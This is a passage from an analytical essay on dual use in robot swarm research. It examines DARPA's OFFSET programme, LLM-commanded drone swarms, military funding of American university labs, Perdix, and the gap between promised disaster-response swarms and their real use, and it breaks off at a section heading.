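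**Command authority.** An auction picks the robot that can reach a site most efficiently, but it doesn't determine whether anyone may attack the site. Robots also don't gain permission to fire by agreeing that they have found a tank. At Fort Campbell, a commander chose the objectives and an operator gave the orders. Northrop staff filled both roles. Taranta and colleagues preferred central bidding partly because it gave more control and made clear which vehicles would take a job. It also reduced radio traffic.

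That choice moves RISE away from the usual idea of a swarm. Its makers say "multi-robot system" is the more accurate term, and under the stricter definition that Winfield and colleagues use, the version with central bidding would not count as a swarm. It also meant that vehicles that lost contact with the central program could not receive new commands. Heron's auctions reduced this problem by passing jobs through other robots, and the RISE team planned to distribute its own program too. Decentralisation makes a military swarm harder to stop but also harder to command. This conflict matters much less when the worst outcome is that a robot visits the same house twice.

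**Testing against an opponent.** Some of the tags at Fort Campbell had radio transmitters that could disable a passing robot, but all except 26 of the tags were static. Searching for a lost hiker is a better test in one respect, because the hiker moves and the search area grows with time. But hikers do not usually study the swarm and change their behaviour to defeat it. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier trials in which military researchers had two drone swarms fight each other for control of the air.

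None of these six problems makes the premise false. An attack swarm can use the same coordination software as a rescue swarm, and the RISE work suggests that engineers can change its tactics quickly. But the premise is narrower than it sounds, because a force that borrowed the coordination methods would still have to do most of the work, and rescue research would offer little help with recognition, weapons safety and command.

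### Commands in plain language

Language models could reduce the work of giving a swarm a new purpose. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one may be on fire. A model marks places to inspect on an old aerial map. Ordinary software divides these places among up to five drones, and a small vision model answers a yes-or-no question about each camera frame, such as whether flames or smoke are visible. In simulation, the drones located the fire, crash or oil spill in 244 of 255 missions.

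The researchers deliberately did not let the language model divide the routes among the drones. In a prototype, one model had silently rescaled the map coordinates and shifted every route. The final version uses a fixed rule, similar to an auction, that assigns the farthest places first, each to the drone whose round trip stays shortest. Adding drones soon stopped helping, because each had to fly out to the area and back. The average flight took 505 seconds with one drone and 363 with five.

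The purpose of the mission here depends mostly on wording. The same design served four kinds of civilian search without a separate detector for each. It would probably also make a move to military reconnaissance easier, which strengthens the case that civilian and military uses share methods beyond coordination. The results are much less encouraging for acting on detections automatically. A typical mission produced 37 reported frames, and in the wildfire scenario the median share that showed the fire was only 57%. A rescuer can look through the frames and discard the mistakes. The incidents were also synthetic, the simulation did not model wind, batteries or obstacles, and the researchers chose the questions and thresholds on the same maps they used for the test, so the 96% success rate may not hold in real flights.

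In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave language models a larger role. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, commanded simulated drones step by step in coverage, formation and irrigation missions. Without planning tools and automatic checks, the models were unreliable even on simple tasks. The newer models that Sautenkov and colleagues used completed the planning stage in every mission. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from better models, because the newer models also had less to do.

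Learned control may carry over less easily than control by formula. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-robot Task Allocation for Multi-object Transportation with Infeasible Tasks* uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to divide transport jobs among robots. A programmer can repurpose a coverage formula by changing φ, but a learned rule depends on the rewards and simulated world it was trained with, so a new purpose may require retraining. The training method would still carry over, as would the simulator if it were general enough.

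### From theory paper to working system

Righetti and Boulanin rank robotics work by how mature it is and how much expertise someone would need to reuse it for harm. Their scale helps to separate kinds of swarm research that are all called "dual use". Software that researchers have run on a few real robots falls between the simulations and RISE. An example is ROS2swarm, a package of swarm behaviours that Taranta and colleagues review.

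| Kind of work | Example | What a military user would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Theory paper | Coverage formula from Cortés and colleagues | Nearly everything, including the software |
| Simulation | One-sentence missions from Sautenkov and colleagues | Real aircraft, flight in wind, far fewer false alarms |
| Tested software | ROS2swarm, on six robots | Networking for large groups, command tools, a way to change tactics without restarting |
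| Complete system | RISE, on 174 vehicles | Real weapons and target recognition, better navigation, trials against an opponent |

More mature work is often harder to obtain. Anybody can read the coverage formula, but people who want the RISE software have to apply to Northrop Grumman, which maintains it with the US government. The published paper still includes useful lessons, such as which networking approach failed and at roughly what scale. Righetti and Boulanin add that openness alone does not make work easy to reuse, since even experts may struggle with code that lacks testing and documentation.

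The scale also depends on who is borrowing. A defence contractor with a hundred engineers can start from a theory paper and may need nothing else from a university, but a small armed group would need something close to a finished product. Righetti and Boulanin warn that home-made mobile weapons are within reach of "any motivated individual or group". That is plausible for a single drone with a bomb, but RISE took a large company, military ranges and four years, and its robots still could not get through a door reliably. Cheaper hardware and better software have surely lowered the cost since 2021, though probably not to that of a hobby project.

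Making a rescue swarm work better therefore also makes more of it useful to an army. A rescue project that stops at a formula or a simulation gives an armed force little that it could not find in a textbook. But a swarm that fire crews could depend on would need robust radios, navigation inside buildings and a way to keep hundreds of robots running, and RISE's engineers struggled with all of these.

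## Military money in American university swarm research

The United States publishes enough about its defence research for outsiders to check whether security agencies fund much of the university work on swarms. The best-documented case is OFFSET, the DARPA programme for which Northrop Grumman built RISE. DARPA started it in 2017 to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground robots for fighting in cities. Universities took part from the start, and some announced how much money they received and how they would use it.

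### How OFFSET divided the work

DARPA hired two companies, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, as "swarm systems integrators". Each had to build a complete swarm, including the robots, a simulator, an interface for the commander and an open architecture that outsiders could plug their own software into. Smaller teams won short contracts, called sprints, to supply new parts. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) lists six sprint themes: swarm tactics, swarm autonomy, human-swarm teaming, virtual environments, artificial intelligence and physical testbeds.

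This arrangement suited universities because a professor with a promising search algorithm did not need to own 200 robots or an urban test site. It also suited DARPA because sprint teams had to fit their work into a system that a defence contractor was already running on military ranges, whereas academic work often stops at a paper or a simulation.

Copeland's *Maryland researchers awarded DARPA grant to develop robotic swarm strategies* lists the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon University, alongside three companies, among the first group of sprint teams. In the fifth sprint, universities and their laboratories won five of the nine contracts named in DARPA's *OFFSET Awards Contracts to Advance Swarm Tactics for Urban Missions* (2020). Michigan Technological University won two, and Texas A&M, Northwestern and the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins won one each. The tactics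 teams worked towards missions such as to "seize key urban terrain" within eight square city blocks. Their proposals included hiding the swarm's intentions and disrupting the opponent's decisions. They also included updating maps and keeping the robots in contact indoors, two capabilities a rescue team would also want.

Only some of the funding amounts are public. Oregon State University announced that Raytheon's team would receive up to $7.1 million, to be shared among the university, Raytheon BBN and a research firm. Julie Adams, a computer scientist at Oregon State, was the only university principal investigator on either integrator team. She worked on a "swarm interaction grammar", which translates manoeuvres such as flanking or setting up a perimeter into actions that robots can carry out. She also planned ways for soldiers to command the swarm and receive information from it, including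 speech, gestures and a vibrating belt.

Maryland received $646,000 for nine months. Four professors, about five graduate students and four undergraduates were to spend six months developing surveillance strategies and three months testing them on robots. Their software would let a swarm use different strategies in different parts of a city at once and adapt to sensor errors and moving obstacles.

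Much of the academic work behind OFFSET was already military before any university issued a press release about it, so the armed forces were not adopting a civilian invention. Taranta and colleagues trace OFFSET's method of breaking missions down into tactics partly to experiments at the Naval Postgraduate School, a university for military officers. Timothy Chung, OFFSET's programme manager, had earlier worked on a project in which two people controlled fifty aircraft.

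### What the final experiment showed

The first field experiment took place at a New York Fire Department training site in March 2018, and the later ones on military ranges. For the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the organisers invented an enemy developing a "weaponized contagion" in the town's buildings. The two integrators' swarms, with more than 300 vehicles in total, worked together there.

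*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that Raytheon's team had hoped to bring 250 vehicles but had only 183. The fleet was made up of 139 drones and 44 ground robots, all commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. At those prices the fleet cost roughly $450,000, before the team added sensors and computers to some of the vehicles. That is little compared with a contract of up to $7.1 million, and it fits Verbruggen's expectation that the software would be expensive and the drones cheap.

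Many of the difficulties were mundane. Satellite positioning could be wrong by five metres, so the crew parked the vehicles five metres apart, in a launch zone that DARPA had deliberately kept small. Inspecting one building took five drones, one for each side and one for the roof, and their batteries lasted between 10 and 20 minutes. A drone whose path was blocked had to hover while it looked for another route, which drained its battery faster. Each vehicle planned its own route, but messages went through a mobile-network base station and a central dispatcher, so a drone behind a building could lose contact with the rest.

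In February 2024 Oregon State University announced that the experiment had shown one person could supervise more than 100 robots without "an undue workload". But later in the same announcement, Adams said that the estimate of the commander's workload "frequently" crossed the overload threshold, though only for a few minutes at a time, and that the commander still completed the missions. The university also said that the researchers deployed swarms of up to 250 vehicles, but that number was the team's goal, not the size of its fleet.

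Some university contributions were further from use. Michigan Tech researchers worked on a sensor that could see through walls, but no such sensor existed for the drones to carry. In an earlier experiment, the drones flew around real buildings while software generated the floor plans and the soldiers inside. The fixed-wing aircraft that Johns Hopkins brought to Fort Campbell were real and could make sharp manoeuvres in narrow streets without hitting anything.

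Chung said afterwards that the capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". This was fair for mapping and watching a town if the radios weren't jammed, but optimistic for the urban raid later in the mission, in which Northrop's robots took little part.

### What each audience heard

DARPA put the word "offensive" in the programme's name. When Oregon State announced the contract, it said the swarm would help the US military in urban combat. At Maryland, Copeland gave the programme's full name but described its purpose as helping people with "tasks such as surveillance in complex and changing urban settings", without mentioning combat.

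DARPA gave the mildest description of the swarms. In spring 2018 its spokesman, Jared Adams, told The Diamondback, Maryland's student newspaper, that they would not be lethal and would only collect intelligence. He said they would reduce the need to send troops to "clear the area of insurgents or bad actors". Michael Otte, one of the Maryland professors, gave finding a lost child and resolving a hostage situation as possible uses. He compared the technology to a hammer, which can build a house or hurt someone.

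The spokesman was right that the test robots carried no weapons, but his claim that they would only collect intelligence is hard to reconcile with what followed. At Fort Campbell, Northrop's robots could simulate payloads that included electronic warfare, covering fire and an anti-personnel weapon. Raytheon's planning software let a commander arrange a mission in phases, and Brown and Adams give the example of surveillance, then locating a confirmed enemy, then "neutralizing" that enemy. The newspaper paraphrased the spokesman, so he may have meant only Maryland's part, and the scenarios became more ambitious after 2018. Even so, a student who relied on his statement to decide whether to join the project would have misunderstood the programme's purpose.

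By 2024 Oregon State had started describing the work's civilian uses first. Its announcement began with firefighting, parcel delivery and disaster response, and mentioned DARPA and the programme's full name only later. Adams had a reasonable basis for this, since a finding about how many robots one person can supervise also applies to delivery drones. But the civilian uses came after the military ones, which makes the work an example of what Forge calls "reverse dual use".

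None of these universities hid its sponsor. They framed the research by choosing which use to mention first. That choice cannot have won them DARPA's money, because the researchers had applied to a programme with an openly military name. If the softer descriptions influenced anyone, it was probably students, colleagues and neighbours, whose goodwill a laboratory also needs.

### Objections at Pennsylvania, and none at Nebraska

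The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory received $5.5 million from DARPA to develop autonomous flying robots, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Dept. of Defense grant for drone-like research raises ethical questions*. A local group, the Brandywine Peace Community, held two demonstrations that year against the laboratory's drone research. Marge Van Cleef, who organised them, called the university "a major military researcher in robotics and drone applications" and wanted the public to know what else was happening there.

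Michael Borda, of the university's research office, replied that defence grants follow the same principles as other federal grants and that researchers who take defence money are free to publish. This is a good answer to concerns about secret research, but not to objections to helping the military at all. Free publication also lets other countries' armed forces read the results.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the university who had worked at the Pentagon, said that the university's defence grants were essentially for "really basic science or analysis". Yet the newspaper reported that this grant was for robots able to find and choose targets without human intervention. If that is accurate, "basic" does not describe the work well. However, the newspaper did not quote the grant, and roboticists also use "target" for any place a robot has to reach or object it has to find. The article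 does not mention swarms either, so the $5.5 million shows military funding of a leading laboratory for flying robots, but is only indirect evidence of military funding for swarm research.

Claire Finkelstein, a law professor there, pointed out that the research might have a dual use and said that its future purposes were "nothing that anyone can control". That goes too far, because although researchers can't control what strangers do with a published algorithm, they do choose their sponsors, and one future use is easy to foresee when the sponsor runs a drone programme. Finkelstein and Horowitz also defended military robotics itself. She argued that robots could keep soldiers out of danger, and he argued that greater precision could reduce civilian deaths. Those arguments at least address the protesters' objection, unlike the appeal to basic science.

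A swarm project at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln had no civilian label. The Army Research Laboratory paid $250,000 for an algorithm to control swarms on missions of "intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance". The money came through the university's National Strategic Research Institute, a defence research institute sponsored by US Strategic Command. A large "mothership" drone would drop several small ones in flight while others took off from the ground. The drones would then survey an area together, outdoors and without Wi-Fi, using cheap parts. The project would also test whether radars could track them, so that the Army could learn how to defend against swarms.

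Five doctoral students and two undergraduates joined the project. Their participation shows that a laboratory can recruit students for openly military swarm research, but one small team is little evidence of how many others stayed away. Justin Bradley, who led the team, was excited about the project because it would take his drones outside. He had long thought that indoor experiments held the field back.

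When Adams joined OFFSET, she similarly complained that researchers had nowhere to test large swarms under realistic conditions. Defence agencies can offer ranges, crews and hundreds of vehicles, none of which a typical research grant will buy. Researchers who want to know whether their algorithm works in wind and behind concrete may care more about these resources than about how the project's purpose is described.

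### Perdix, from students to fighter jets

The Perdix drone weighs 290 grams and has a wingspan of 30 centimetres. Aeronautics students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conceived and built the first one in 2010, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In 2013, engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the university's defence research centre, began modifying the design for military use. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which looks for new uses for existing technology, paid for successive versions made from commercial parts.

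The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* gives the sequence of tests:

- In September 2014 the Air Force dropped Perdix drones from the flare canisters of F-16 fighters.
- In September 2015 the drones flew 90 missions during an exercise in Alaska, including one as a swarm of 20.
- In October 2016 three F/A-18 fighters released 103 of them over China Lake, California.

The Department of Defense announced the 2016 test the following January. The drones had survived ejection at six-tenths of the speed of sound and at minus 10 degrees Celsius. They had no leader, made decisions collectively, adapted their formations to circumstances, and closed gaps when other drones dropped out. An operator chose a "play", such as watching a field, and the drones worked out how to do it. They could not switch to a different play on their own, which kept their behaviour predictable. The Pentagon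 was looking for companies that could build them in batches of up to 1,000.

Perdix went from a student project to being launched from a fighter jet in four years, which often makes it an attractive example for people who worry about campus research. The documented transfer, however, was of an aircraft design. The fact sheet credits MIT's aeronautics department with "an initial design" and Lincoln Laboratory with developing the drone, and neither it nor the Pentagon's announcement credits the students with the swarm software. The first swarm test listed in the fact sheet was in 2015, two years after the military laboratory took over.

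Neither document gives the students' original purpose or their sponsor. Perdix is therefore good evidence that student work can reach the armed forces, but it does little to show that a civilian label helped. MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, so the design did not have to leave the university.

### The programmes of 2026

The clearest follow-up to OFFSET was a modest one, a demonstration that DARPA scheduled at an Army exercise at Fort Benning in February 2022. OFFSET's link to the Pentagon's current programmes is harder to establish.

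The program most like OFFSET is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch commands into instructions for a mixed fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, wanted people to command the machines in plain language instead of "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Vendors compete in a series of sprints and are eliminated if they fail one.

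OFFSET attempted something similar, also with a single operator and several kinds of vehicle, and used the same word for its stages of work. But the launch notice doesn't mention OFFSET or any university, and neither does Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), which carried the Pentagon's progress report in November. The Pentagon will not publish the results until the challenge ends. A competitor may well have hired OFFSET's engineers or learned from its published mistakes, though a press release probably wouldn't mention it. So far, nobody has documented a connection beyond these similarities.

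Other current efforts, such as the Drone Dominance programme, have less to do with university swarm research. The programme buys small drones in bulk, which does not by itself make them coordinate. After its second competition, the Pentagon planned to order about 60,000 drones from the winning companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Experts consulted for *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry* (Terrill, 2026) see the competition as part of a wider shift in how the Pentagon acquires technology and cultivates defence start-ups.

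The Pentagon is also reorganising the forces that will use these machines. In September, Vincent (2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a command to bring military drone operations together. An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is a likely customer for swarm software. All of these programmes are openly military and deal mainly with companies, so any university research that feeds them does so through earlier work or through the people the companies hire.

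### How large is the military share?

Nobody appears to have published the share of American swarm papers that had defence funding. One reason is that the obvious way to count them, searching by authors' employers, does not work. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that the Pentagon often pays universities through grants and contracts. The resulting papers may have no author from the department, so the search will miss them.

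*Contemporary Research Trends in Response Robotics* (2021) ranks the agencies that funded robotics papers from the leading institutions in response robotics, the field that builds robots for disasters and other emergencies. Four of the top ten agencies are American, and three of those four are military. Between 1991 and 2020, the Office of Naval Research supported 112 of the papers, DARPA 75 and the Army Research Laboratory 44. Some papers may be counted under more than one agency. The counts also cover all of robotics, so they show that military agencies are prominent sponsors of institutions known for disaster robots, but not what fraction of swarm research those agencies fund.

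*Analyse der Entwicklungstreiber militärischer Schwarmdrohnen durch Natural Language Processing* (2022) analysed 946 studies of military drone swarms and found that the United States produced the most, followed by Britain and Germany. Because it covered only military studies, it cannot show what share of all swarm research is military.

Calls for proposals show that there is demand. In the Defense Department documents that Widder and colleagues collected, the Army Corps of Engineers asks for better sensors for "drone swarms" to monitor human movement. But a call describes only what an agency hopes to buy, and Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts actually awarded would add to their analysis.

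The premise that security agencies fund much of the university work is therefore well supported for large outdoor experiments. OFFSET, a military programme, involved at least seven universities or their laboratories, and the Pentagon's 71% share of federal money for experimental development on campus makes it likely that OFFSET was typical. The premise remains unproven for theory and simulation. The cases here are also a biased sample, because they became known through their military sponsorship, while small laboratory projects with NSF grants do not attract protesters or reporters.

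A better count would record the sponsors acknowledged in every American swarm paper from a given period. Whoever did the count would still have to decide how to classify papers with mixed funding. The coverage formula from Cortés and colleagues had both civil and military sponsors, so their paper could count as military, civilian, or partly each.

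## Disaster response as the stated purpose, and the record

Swarm researchers who name a civilian use often choose disaster response. Disaster response is a good case for testing whether a stated civilian purpose matches what developers build and customers buy, because engineers publish field reports on the robots that rescuers take to real disasters.

### Why disasters appeal

Disaster response is a real need. More than one and a half million people died in natural and man-made disasters between 2000 and 2014, according to *Multi-Agent Systems for Search and Rescue Applications* (Drew, 2021), a review of the field. A disaster area can be far too large for one robot, and a group of robots can keep working after losing one. Rescue crews already divide the ground into a grid and work in parallel. Disasters are also a demanding test because smoke, shifting debris and metal wreckage interfere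 with cameras and radios.

The search problem is mathematically convenient too. Suppose each drone flies at speed v and its camera covers a strip of width w. If N drones never search the same ground twice, they cover an area A in the time

T = A / (N · v · w)

One drone flying at 10 metres a second and scanning a strip 50 metres wide takes about five and a half hours to search 10 square kilometres. Ten drones take 33 minutes. Drew puts the longest flight of a small autonomous drone at about 30 minutes in ideal conditions, so ten drones nearly finish on one battery each, while a single drone needs twelve flights. A researcher can simulate this problem, scatter victims at random and plot the time saved as the number of drones grows. There is no opponent to model, and nobody disputes that finding victims sooner is better. The calculation leaves out whether the camera can recognise a person under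 a sheet of roofing and whether anyone is free to dig them out.

Vijay Kumar, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed small flying robots for use in earthquakes and fires and objected when people grouped them with weapons. Scientific American's *Civilian Drones to Change How We Respond to Emergencies* reports that he called them "aerial robots" and said that the word "drones" "implies my robots are stupid, and they're not". Protesters often stood outside his laboratory with posters bearing his name. The article says they had concluded from his government grants that he was helping to develop armed drones, but that his work was strictly peaceful.

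Kumar's objection combines two differences, purpose and intelligence. Rescue robots and armed drones do have different purposes, but intelligence does not distinguish them, because armed forces want intelligent aircraft too. His robots could take one command as a group and work out among themselves how to map a building, which is close to what DARPA wanted from OFFSET. The article does not name the agencies that funded his grants, but his university's robotics laboratory received $5.5 million from DARPA for autonomous flying robots. The protesters' suspicion was therefore more reasonable than the article suggests, although military funding does not prove that Kumar had a military aim.

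Defence funders also describe their contests in terms of rescue. NATO's Science for Peace and Security Programme supported SAPIENCE, a series of drone contests for four universities in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Austria. The tasks include mapping areas that lack satellite positioning, finding victims and delivering aid to them, according to Nelson (2025), in *NATO drone competition highlightes use of autonomous technology in disaster relief*. The 2025 round took place in Alabama, on a range for testing drones and defences against them.

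The DARPA Triage Challenge asks teams to find casualties with drones and ground robots and judge who needs help first. DARPA's page about it, *Transforming Combat Casualty Care*, has a military heading but mostly describes mass-casualty events in general. The University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again* goes further, describing the 2025 round as two "simulated disaster scenarios", an air crash by day and an assault on a convoy by night. Most readers would not think of an attack on a convoy when they hear "disaster", though a medic needs much the same information after an attack as after a crash.

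### What rescuers have used

Drew found at least 40 documented cases of robots helping in disasters between 2001 and early 2021. Only four involved three or more robots at the same time, and in two of those, both with marine robots, the robots had some autonomy. The robots did not explicitly cooperate in any of the 40 cases. Unpublished disaster responses could raise the total, but a team that had used a cooperating swarm in a real disaster would have had strong reason to publish.

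Drones have since become a familiar tool for rescuers, but swarms have not. When two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026, drones were in the air within minutes, according to DroneLife, a trade site. One difficulty was coordinating all the aircraft. Software that coordinates one operator's swarm would not solve that problem by itself, because the aircraft at a disaster may belong to many operators.

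*From Human Teams to Autonomous Swarms* (Bialas, Mohebbi and colleagues, January 2026) reported that rescuers still used drones ad hoc and under manual control. The paper's own rescue swarm flew only in simulation. In October the US Department of Homeland Security took first responders to El Paso, Texas, to try out new equipment, including mesh radios and one remote-controlled four-legged robot (Newsroom America, *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach*, 2026).

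Cooperating robots have appeared mainly in demonstrations and contests. DroneLife (2025) reported on Operation Fire Swarm 2, in which several autonomous aircraft communicated with each other in flight and responded to simulated wildfires. The long-term idea is for crewed aircraft to fight a fire by day and autonomous ones to fight it at night. The organisers' press release called it the first live operation of its kind, which can only be true of a narrow category because the Pentagon's Perdix drones had coordinated in flight by 2016.

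The Triage Challenge held its final at Disaster City, Texas, in November 2026. The organisers simulated the aftermath of a tornado at an open-air market, with 54 casualties, some of them in basements, collapsed buildings and cars. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that the University of Maryland's team won $1.5 million with custom-built drones and three robot dogs. These robots were much closer to a working rescue team than anything in Drew's count, but they were used in a contest with simulated casualties.

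Another contest produced weaker results. XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, offered $11 million for new ways to detect and fight wildfires. Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE* describes the finals for autonomous firefighting systems in Alaska in June 2026. Each system had ten minutes to find and put out a fire somewhere within 1,000 square kilometres, without attacking a decoy barbecue or campfire. Three teams remained after the others withdrew. Anduril, an American defence company, failed to detect either of its first two test fires, partly because its machines gave conflicting reports of what was there. Anduril later received $2.2 million, but no team won the grand prize.

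No well-documented case of a cooperating swarm at a real disaster seems to have appeared since Drew's review.

### Reading a pulse from the air

A swarm that finds casualties is more useful if it can also tell who is in danger. Longo's report on human-swarm teams cites a drone experiment that measured heart rate with an overall error of 14.3 beats per minute and failed in a third of recordings. The experiment comes from *For Heart Rate Assessments from Drone Footage in Disaster Scenarios* (Mösch, Barz and colleagues, 2023). Its method detects the slight change in how much light the skin reflects with each heartbeat. A camera records the forehead and cheeks, and software removes the effects of movement and lighting, then looks for a regular pulse.

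The 14.3 is a root-mean-squared error, the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more than they would in an ordinary average. Errors of 5 and 25 beats, for example, average 15 but have a root-mean-squared error of 18. The 14.3 also excludes 12 of the 36 recordings, which were unusable, six because the drone lost the face and six because the face was overexposed.

Measurement error matters most near a threshold. Suppose a triage rule gives priority to anyone whose heart rate is above 120. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a person whose true rate is 110 has roughly a one-in-four chance of reading above 120.

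The conditions were easy in some respects, because the 18 volunteers were healthy, aged between 20 and 36, and mostly white, and they sat still five metres from the camera. But wind of about 14 metres a second pushed the drone up to 80 centimetres out of position. The error fell to 11.4 beats in the steadiest, best-exposed recordings and rose to 19.3 in the worst ones.

Mösch and colleagues think the method could provide rough estimates in an emergency, though they accept that an error near 20 is too large for triage. They expect blood and dirt to make the readings worse, and they warn that the method tends to be less accurate on darker skin. Averaging readings from several drones would reduce random errors, but not an error that skin colour causes in every reading. Later that year, Pająk, Przybyło and Augustyniak (2023) wrote in *Touchless Heart Rate Monitoring from an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle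 Using Videoplethysmography* that no existing method gives heart rates good enough even for triage when the measurement is unplanned and rescuers cannot easily reach the victim.

Breathing is also hard to judge from a hovering drone. *Real-time breath recognition by movies from a small drone* found that assessments were accurate when the drone landed on the volunteer's body but much less accurate when it hovered. About 30% of the wrong answers in the hovering tests were complete misses. Landing on each casualty would use up much of the time a swarm saves, and it would be unsafe for someone with broken ribs.

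These studies suggest that some researchers take rescue seriously, since a drone built only to find targets would not need to measure a pulse. But armed forces could also use such a drone to check casualties. A German civil ministry funded the project that supplied the drone for Mösch and colleagues, while *Remote monitoring of cardiorespiratory signals from a hovering unmanned aerial vehicle* (Al-Naji, Perera and Chahl, 2017) had a co-author with a post at Australia's defence research organisation.

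### STEADFAST: both uses in the title

The full title of STEADFAST, the Dutch project for which Longo wrote, ends with "for Military and First Responder Operations". Tilburg University's *Large NWO grant for research into swarms of small drones* (2024) announced the project's €2.7 million grant, at least part of which comes from the Dutch Research Council (NWO), a civil funder. Tilburg leads the project with partners that include defence bodies, first responders and, according to the University of Twente, the defence and technology company Thales. The project runs from December 2024 to December 2029.

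The aim is to use many tiny, low-flying drones to give a commander a quick picture of a dangerous place. Tilburg University says the drones should work without satellite positioning. To save energy, the researchers are studying dynamic vision sensors, which are cameras whose pixels report only changes in brightness, and processing loosely modelled on the brain. They also plan to adjust the swarm's autonomy to the operator's mental workload.

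Longo says such systems can estimate workload from brain activity, heart rate, breathing and eye movements. If this data is gathered to detect fatigue, an employer might later use it to help decide on promotions. Operators who hand their hardest cases to the software may also lose practice in judging such cases, though they remain responsible for the results.

The project's descriptions barely distinguish disaster response from military use. Marie Šafář-Postma, who leads the project, gives "a terrorist attack or a natural disaster" as examples of when the drones would help. The research council, quoted in the Dutch technology magazine Computable, wants both soldiers and first responders to respond faster and make better decisions, and hopes to limit collateral damage. The University of Twente writes that situational awareness is critical for disaster response, "particularly for military (special)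 operations".

Some of the technical requirements fit a military mission better than disaster response. The planned simulations take place in cities and include "hostile events", which a fire brigade would seldom need to simulate. The requirement to fly without satellite positioning is more ambiguous, because an enemy can jam the signal but a concrete roof can also block it.

Šafář-Postma says experts in law and military ethics joined because the work should meet conditions society wants guaranteed. The ethics team's first product was an earlier version of Longo's report. It proposes letting a swarm search and map by itself while people decide on rescue priorities and acceptable risks. It also supports firm limits to stop a casualty-triage system from gradually becoming a surveillance or targeting system.

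That limit is harder to apply to STEADFAST than to an ordinary rescue project, because soldiers are among its intended users from the start. It would have to separate military reconnaissance from targeting, but one purpose of reconnaissance is to find targets. Longo addresses this by asking that people keep control over what a military swarm collects and which categories it uses. But the report calls its design proposals working hypotheses, so their effect depends on whether the engineers and the armed forces adopt them.

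STEADFAST's full title includes both a civilian and a military purpose, so the project does not support the charge that one hides the other. It does complicate the count of military funding, because a database that sorted projects by funder would probably record its research council money as civilian.

Japan's economic-security research programme, known as the K Program, includes research on distributed control of several small drones and on safe drone flights in disasters and emergencies. Armed forces as well as rescue services could use this research. But the programme's themes do not show that the swarm work was funded for use in emergencies, or that the armed forces have received any of the results.

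### Three explanations for the gap

Public evidence does not prove that researchers promise rescue insincerely to make military work acceptable, as critics may suspect. Proof would require private evidence, such as researchers promising rescue to one reader of a proposal and weapons to another. There is some circumstantial evidence, since even Drew's review of rescue robots appeared in a journal collection on defence, military and surveillance robotics, and a US intelligence fellowship funded the work. But Drew concluded that multi-robot systems were not ready for search and rescue, which someone using rescue as a cover story would be unlikely to write. DARPA also did not hide its military purpose, as its heading about combat casualties is on a public page. India is harder to judge, because attack drones followed a disaster-relief contest there.

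Ordinary optimism explains the gap between stated purpose and record better than deception does. Drew points out that academics gain from novelty while rescuers need reliability, and that frequent conference deadlines may make this mismatch worse. Testing robots until they fail takes time and money and rarely produces an exciting paper. Researchers can therefore honestly publish papers on many promising rescue swarms without producing one that a fire crew would trust.

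If optimism explains why disaster-response swarms have fallen short of their promises, military swarms should have fallen short too, and to a large extent they have. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that current "swarms" are best described as one operator controlling several platforms, and that live-fire trials have not yet led to use on a meaningful scale. Ukraine's small groups of coordinating drones are an important exception. Optimism alone cannot explain why soldiers got them before firefighters did.

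Money may explain that difference. Drew finds that rescue robots have an uncertain route to market and that multi-robot rescue gets too little funding, especially in the United States. Drew identified at least five awards that focused on multi-robot systems or on search and rescue, out of more than 200 in the NSF's national robotics programme. Kumar's former students founded a company to develop their flying robots, but it was not yet selling them when Scientific American wrote about it. The Pentagon, by contrast, planned to order about 60,000 small drones after a single competition. Fire services sometimes depend on military equipment. In November 2026 DroneLife reported that a US Marine Corps base was converting military drones into tools for firefighters.

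Still, rescuers may have reasons besides a lack of money for not buying swarms. The XPRIZE contest offered millions of dollars, and nobody met its full challenge. One of the finalists that withdrew, FireSwarm Solutions, had just raised money from investors and wanted to concentrate on customers, so there is some civil market. A swarm is also sometimes the wrong tool. Kumar thought his robots could have mapped the radiation inside the Fukushima nuclear plant before people went in. According to Drew, communications there still worked and finding victims was not urgent, but the robots had to withstand radiation. One radiation-hardened robot might therefore have been more useful than twenty ordinary ones.

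Optimism and a weak civil market together explain most of the gap between the stated purpose and the record, and neither implies that anyone lied. But the weak market can still contribute to the spread of military capability. If no fire service can afford a rescue swarm, the engineer who sincerely built it for rescue may have only military customers left, and the swarm can reach an army without any change in the engineer's intentions.

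### The long wait for basic research

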